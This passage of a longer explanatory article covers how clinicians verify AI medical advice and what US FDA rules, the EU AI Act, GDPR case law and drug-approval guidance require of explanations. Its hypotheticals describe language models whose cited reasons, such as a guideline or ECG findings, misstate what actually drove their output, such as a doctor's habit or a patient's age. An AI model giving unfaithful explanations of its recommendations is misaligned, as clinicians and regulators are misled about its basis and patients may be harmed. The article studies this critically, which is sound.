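These remedies all depend on a suspicious clinician being able to find out whether the advice is right. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the emergency physician Sam Ashoo divides this check into three steps. The clinician first confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them. She then judges whether the model has interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and the patients they excluded. Finally, she decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits her patient. Ashoo considers the first step straightforward and the second slow, and he doubts that anyone has time for the third.

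Even when a guideline is quoted correctly, the physician must still decide whether it applies to her patient, as with the blood-pressure drug and the patient with failing kidneys. That decision requires much of the reasoning she hoped to avoid, and Ashoo asks why she would then use an AI at all. His objection is weaker when she can check the model's suggestion quickly, as the clinician in Nairobi did with her stethoscope.

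Clinicians often miss errors even when their task includes looking for them. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% found none. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors might do better, as the very experienced mammogram readers did. But those readers still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

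More time would probably help, but it isn't enough. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and access to other resources, and planted errors still misled them. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had less than two minutes per question, by the researchers' estimate, but the software had highlighted the relevant sentences, and they were instructed to judge the citations separately from the answer. Few clinics would make checking that easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, so they may check less in the cases where an independent check would be most valuable.

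Patients are even less able than clinicians to check an explanation, and this adds to their doctors' work. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive at an appointment already convinced by a chatbot's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to find the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of the wrong one, which came with a persuasive explanation.

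## What regulators and courts require to be explained

Clinicians often fail to check a model's advice, but US law relies on their being able to. Software that recommends treatments can escape regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets a health professional review the basis of its recommendations. European law instead entitles hospitals, their staff and sometimes patients to certain information. The rules differ in who must explain what to whom:

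| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Developer | Health professional | The method and evidence behind a recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer | Hospital and its staff | The system and how to interpret its output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system | Person affected | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |
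| EU data protection law | Organisation responsible for the automated decision | Person affected | How it used her data to reach the result |
| Drug approval in the US and EU | Drug company | Regulator | Why the model is good enough for a defined use |

Only the data protection rule clearly concerns the causes of a single output, and it applies to few medical decisions.

### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

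In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from this category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. It isn't binding, so developers may find other ways to meet the law. Exempt software must satisfy all four of these criteria:

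1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes enabling her to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

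In the heart-disease example, a model uses medical information under the first two criteria if it reads the words "flat ST segment" in a cardiologist's report. If it instead measures the ST segment on the trace itself, it is analysing a signal and is a device, no matter how well it explains its answer.

Software that fails a criterion can still be legal, but it counts as a device, and depending on the risk, the developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk devices. Under the fourth criterion, a developer may be able to sell software without first showing the FDA any evidence if a professional can review its recommendations. If the model is opaque, the developer can still sell it by showing that it is safe and effective, which is roughly what people who put tested accuracy first would want.

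Software that gives only one answer has trouble meeting the third criterion, because the FDA holds that a list of options is a "recommendation" under the law but a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction isn't. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, however, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, treats such software as exempt. Another law firm, Covington, reads the change more narrowly, and the FDA's wording supports that reading. The agency has kept its interpretation of the law and said only that it doesn't intend to act on it in these cases, a position it could reverse without any change in the law.

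Covington also points out that the FDA hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. That decision is manageable for a program that handles one disease, but a language model that answers questions about any disease would have to make it for each patient. Whether the developer stayed within the FDA's policy would then depend partly on the model being right.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers can't use the exemption. The FDA considers it a device however good its explanations are, though under older policies the agency doesn't enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. Covington notes that the FDA didn't issue the new policy on health chatbots and symptom checkers that some had hoped for. Excluding patients makes sense because it is hard for them to check an explanation. But the device definition depends on a product's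 intended use, so a company may argue that its general chatbot isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment.

### What the professional has to be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which information it needs, how to obtain it, and why it is relevant
- in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
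- relevant facts about the patient at hand, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

Nearly all of this concerns the system and is the same for every patient. It could show a doctor, for instance, that a tool had been tested mostly on younger people. Only the last item concerns the individual case. The FDA adds that it helps professionals to see how the software's logic applied to their patient, and it expects an account of the basis for the software's recommendations even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against giving professionals too much information, and some developers may have to test whether users can review that basis.

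One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It shows which criteria in a treatment guideline the patient meets and whether any expected information is missing from her record. This explanation is close to ideal because the software produces its list by applying the guideline, so the criteria it shows are the ones that determined its recommendations. A language model may not follow any such procedure. It could list the older man's age, chest pain and ECG findings as inputs without showing the doctor that age had determined the answer.

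The FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. It reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output, and that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The agency may choose not to enforce its requirements for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it intends to regulate the software as a device if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

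Cooley calls this reasoning controversial, since doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The FDA's only support for its concern is a 2004 aerospace article, which is thin, but newer experiments with language models make the concern hard to dismiss. The trial in Pakistan also suggests that having enough time doesn't solve the problem. The FDA's rule removes the cases in which review is nearly impossible, but in the rest the FDA assumes that professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so.

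The FDA has also not explained how a medical chatbot could meet the criterion. The 29 January version of its guidance mentions AI and machine learning only as one kind of general approach that a developer might summarise, so Covington is almost right to describe the guidance as silent on AI.

### An antibiotic with a real citation

Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for it if it meets the other criteria. Suppose a language model does this job. A 68-year-old woman with diabetes has pneumonia but is well enough to be treated at home. The model lists levofloxacin first and a combination of amoxicillin-clavulanate and doxycycline second. It explains in fluent clinical prose that her diabetes calls for broader treatment,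 and it cites a real guideline that recommends both options for patients like her.

A tester then removes levofloxacin from the model's copy of the guideline, and the model still ranks the drug first. When she deletes the sentence "Dr Meyer usually gives levofloxacin" from the patient's notes, the order reverses, so the ranking was determined by Dr Meyer's habit rather than the guideline.

The law doesn't settle whether this software lets the doctor review the basis of its recommendation. It doesn't define "basis", and the FDA's guidance doesn't cover the case, so the arguments below are analysis.

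The developer has a good case that it does. The criterion is meant to ensure that a professional doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. This doctor can open the guideline, see that it recommends levofloxacin for people with diabetes, check that nothing in the patient's history makes the drug dangerous, and decide for herself. On this reading, the basis of a recommendation is the evidence that supports it. The FDA's list of disclosures fits this reading quite well. For a model built with machine learning, the agency recommends a summary of the approach, the data and the validation, none of which would reveal Dr Meyer's influence. If the criterion required a faithful explanation of every output, probably no current language model could meet it, and it would be strange for the FDA not to say so.

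On the other side, a guideline that made no difference to a recommendation isn't its basis in the ordinary sense of the word. The FDA wants developers to identify "the inputs used to generate the recommendations", and Dr Meyer's habit was one of those inputs. In the agency's example of software that ranks chemotherapy drugs, it expects the developer to disclose the basis of the ranking. The pneumonia guideline recommends both treatments without preferring either, so the doctor can confirm that levofloxacin is acceptable but can't learn from anything she reads why it comes first.

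The developer seems to be right about the list of treatments but wrong about their order. A doctor has enough information to judge whether levofloxacin is a reasonable choice, even without knowing why the model suggested it. But if she chooses it over the alternative because the model ranked it first, she is relying on the model for that choice, which the criterion is meant to prevent.

What the developer knows may also matter, because the criterion concerns the software's intended purpose. A developer who has never tested the citations can sincerely present them as the basis for the software's output, but this would be much harder to defend after a test like the one above. A safer design would use ordinary code to match the patient's data to the guideline, and use the language model only for the wording. If the developer can't do this, the product could still go through the FDA's device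 review.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the act lists its use, or because it belongs to a type of product that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I). Medical devices are in the second group if an outside body must assess them before sale, which is usually the case for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

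Article 13 covers what a developer must tell a "deployer", such as a hospital that uses the system. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps to explain its output. A developer must therefore document any explanation feature the system has, but this wording doesn't clearly require the developer to build one.

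The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Awareness of the bias is probably a modest protection, since the physicians in Pakistan had trained for this too. The duty to enable correct interpretation could be more demanding. A developer arguably breaches it if a model's written reasons lead clinicians to believe that the model used the ECG when it actually used the patient's age, because the clinicians are then misinterpreting the output. It is unknown whether a court would accept that argument.

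Neither article applies yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities.

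Products on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A product built on a language model may soon lose the exemption, since replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

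Medical devices may never face these duties in full. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for those products. A separate proposal would exempt AI medical devices from all the high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later reinstate some of them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The law firm Taylor Wessing dates the proposal to December 2025 and expects the revision of device law to settle how the two sets of rules fit together. Under current law, medical devices remain in the high-risk group, as Reed Smith, another law firm, confirms.

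### A right to an explanation that most patients can't use

Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives the affected person a right. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles her to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

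The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which doesn't include ordinary diagnostic software. The older man could not use Article 86 to ask why a hospital's diagnostic device flagged him for heart disease. The annex does list systems for emergency patient triage, setting health insurance prices, and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, so a patient might have a right to an explanation when software helps to refuse her publicly funded treatment.

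Even where the right applies, it concerns the decision more than the model. A hospital might tell a patient that software had rated her case as less urgent, that a nurse had confirmed the rating, and that the main elements were her normal blood pressure and mild pain. This could be a true account of the nurse's decision and still leave out why the software gave its rating. The hospital may not know why, since it usually can't inspect a commercial model.

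It is also unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, because it lies outside the postponed part of the act. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can use the right until then. A patient could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

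The act requires little explanation for patients who use a chatbot at home. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 50, companies have had to design such systems since August 2026 so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Digital Omnibus may help indirectly. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, the Commission's AI Office can order the company to give access to the system and explain it. An auditor with such access could look inside a closed model, which outside researchers cannot do. But this power doesn't cover medical devices, which remain the responsibility of national authorities.

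### A credit score and the procedure "actually applied"

The AI Act leaves intact an older right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

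The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at this rating. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result.

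Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because the customer couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

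Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation. Suppose an insurer's language model automatically refuses to cover the older man partly because of his age, but its written reasons mention only his chest pain and ECG. Those reasons would not accurately describe the procedure actually applied. "We would have accepted you with the same findings at 45" would come much closer, and it is the sort of counterfactual the Court had in mind. To be sure it was true, the insurer would have to rerun the case with his age changed to 45.

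The right has a narrow reach in medicine because it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a doctor considers a model's suggestion and makes up her own mind, the decision isn't solely automated. But if she merely signs off on the output, it may still count as solely automated. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the same reasoning applied in hospitals, patients would have a stronger claim to an explanation when their doctors deferred more to the model. No ruling has yet applied it there, and a doctor's professional duty to judge for herself would be an argument against doing so.

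### Validation for a defined use in drug development

When a drug company uses a model to produce evidence for a drug's approval, it has to justify that use to a regulator with the expertise and time to ask for more information. The FDA proposed an approach in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The company first states the question the model will help to answer and the model's exact role, which the FDA calls its context of use. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model's output and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, it plans and carries out tests suited to that risk, documents the results, and judges whether the model is adequate for this use.

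One of the draft's examples resembles the pneumonia project. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after taking it. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The FDA rates the risk as high because the model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone.

Good validation could catch an error like the asthma rule here, but only if it uses the right outcome. Records of every reaction in the earlier trials would show who is at risk, even though hospital staff treated those patients in time. But if the company trained the model to predict deaths, successful treatment would hide the danger, as it did for the asthmatic patients. The draft asks companies to describe the model's inputs, its features and the reasons for choosing them, which would give a reviewer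 a chance to notice the problem. A company whose model falls short can add other evidence so that less depends on the output, test more rigorously, or change the model.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) puts more weight on interpretability. In a September 2024 reflection paper, it prefers models that people can understand, but accepts a black box if the developer shows that interpretable models perform badly or aren't robust enough. The developer should then explain the model as far as possible, for example with SHAP, the method that the German cardiovascular professionals liked. In January 2026, the two agencies published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, which include a clear context of use and performance testing in proportion to risk.

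AIM-NASH uses an opaque neural network to score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a severe form of fatty liver disease. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug works. The EMA accepted the tool for this purpose in March 2025, after studies compared its readings with those of expert pathologists, and the FDA followed in December. The agencies relied on validation and didn't require a complete account of how the network computes a score. The task is narrow, the model is fixed, and a pathologist looks at the same biopsy and can reject the result.

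Few uses of language models meet those conditions. In July 2025, European officials published draft rules for drug manufacturing, known as Annex 22. The draft advises against using language models in manufacturing steps that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For the fixed models it permits in such steps, it would require manufacturers to validate the model and to record which features contributed to a result, so that somebody can check whether the model relied on appropriate ones.

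The FDA's draft doesn't cover drug discovery. A company seeking approval for ripasudil as a treatment for macular degeneration would have to show that the drug is safe and helps patients, but wouldn't have to explain why Robin proposed it.
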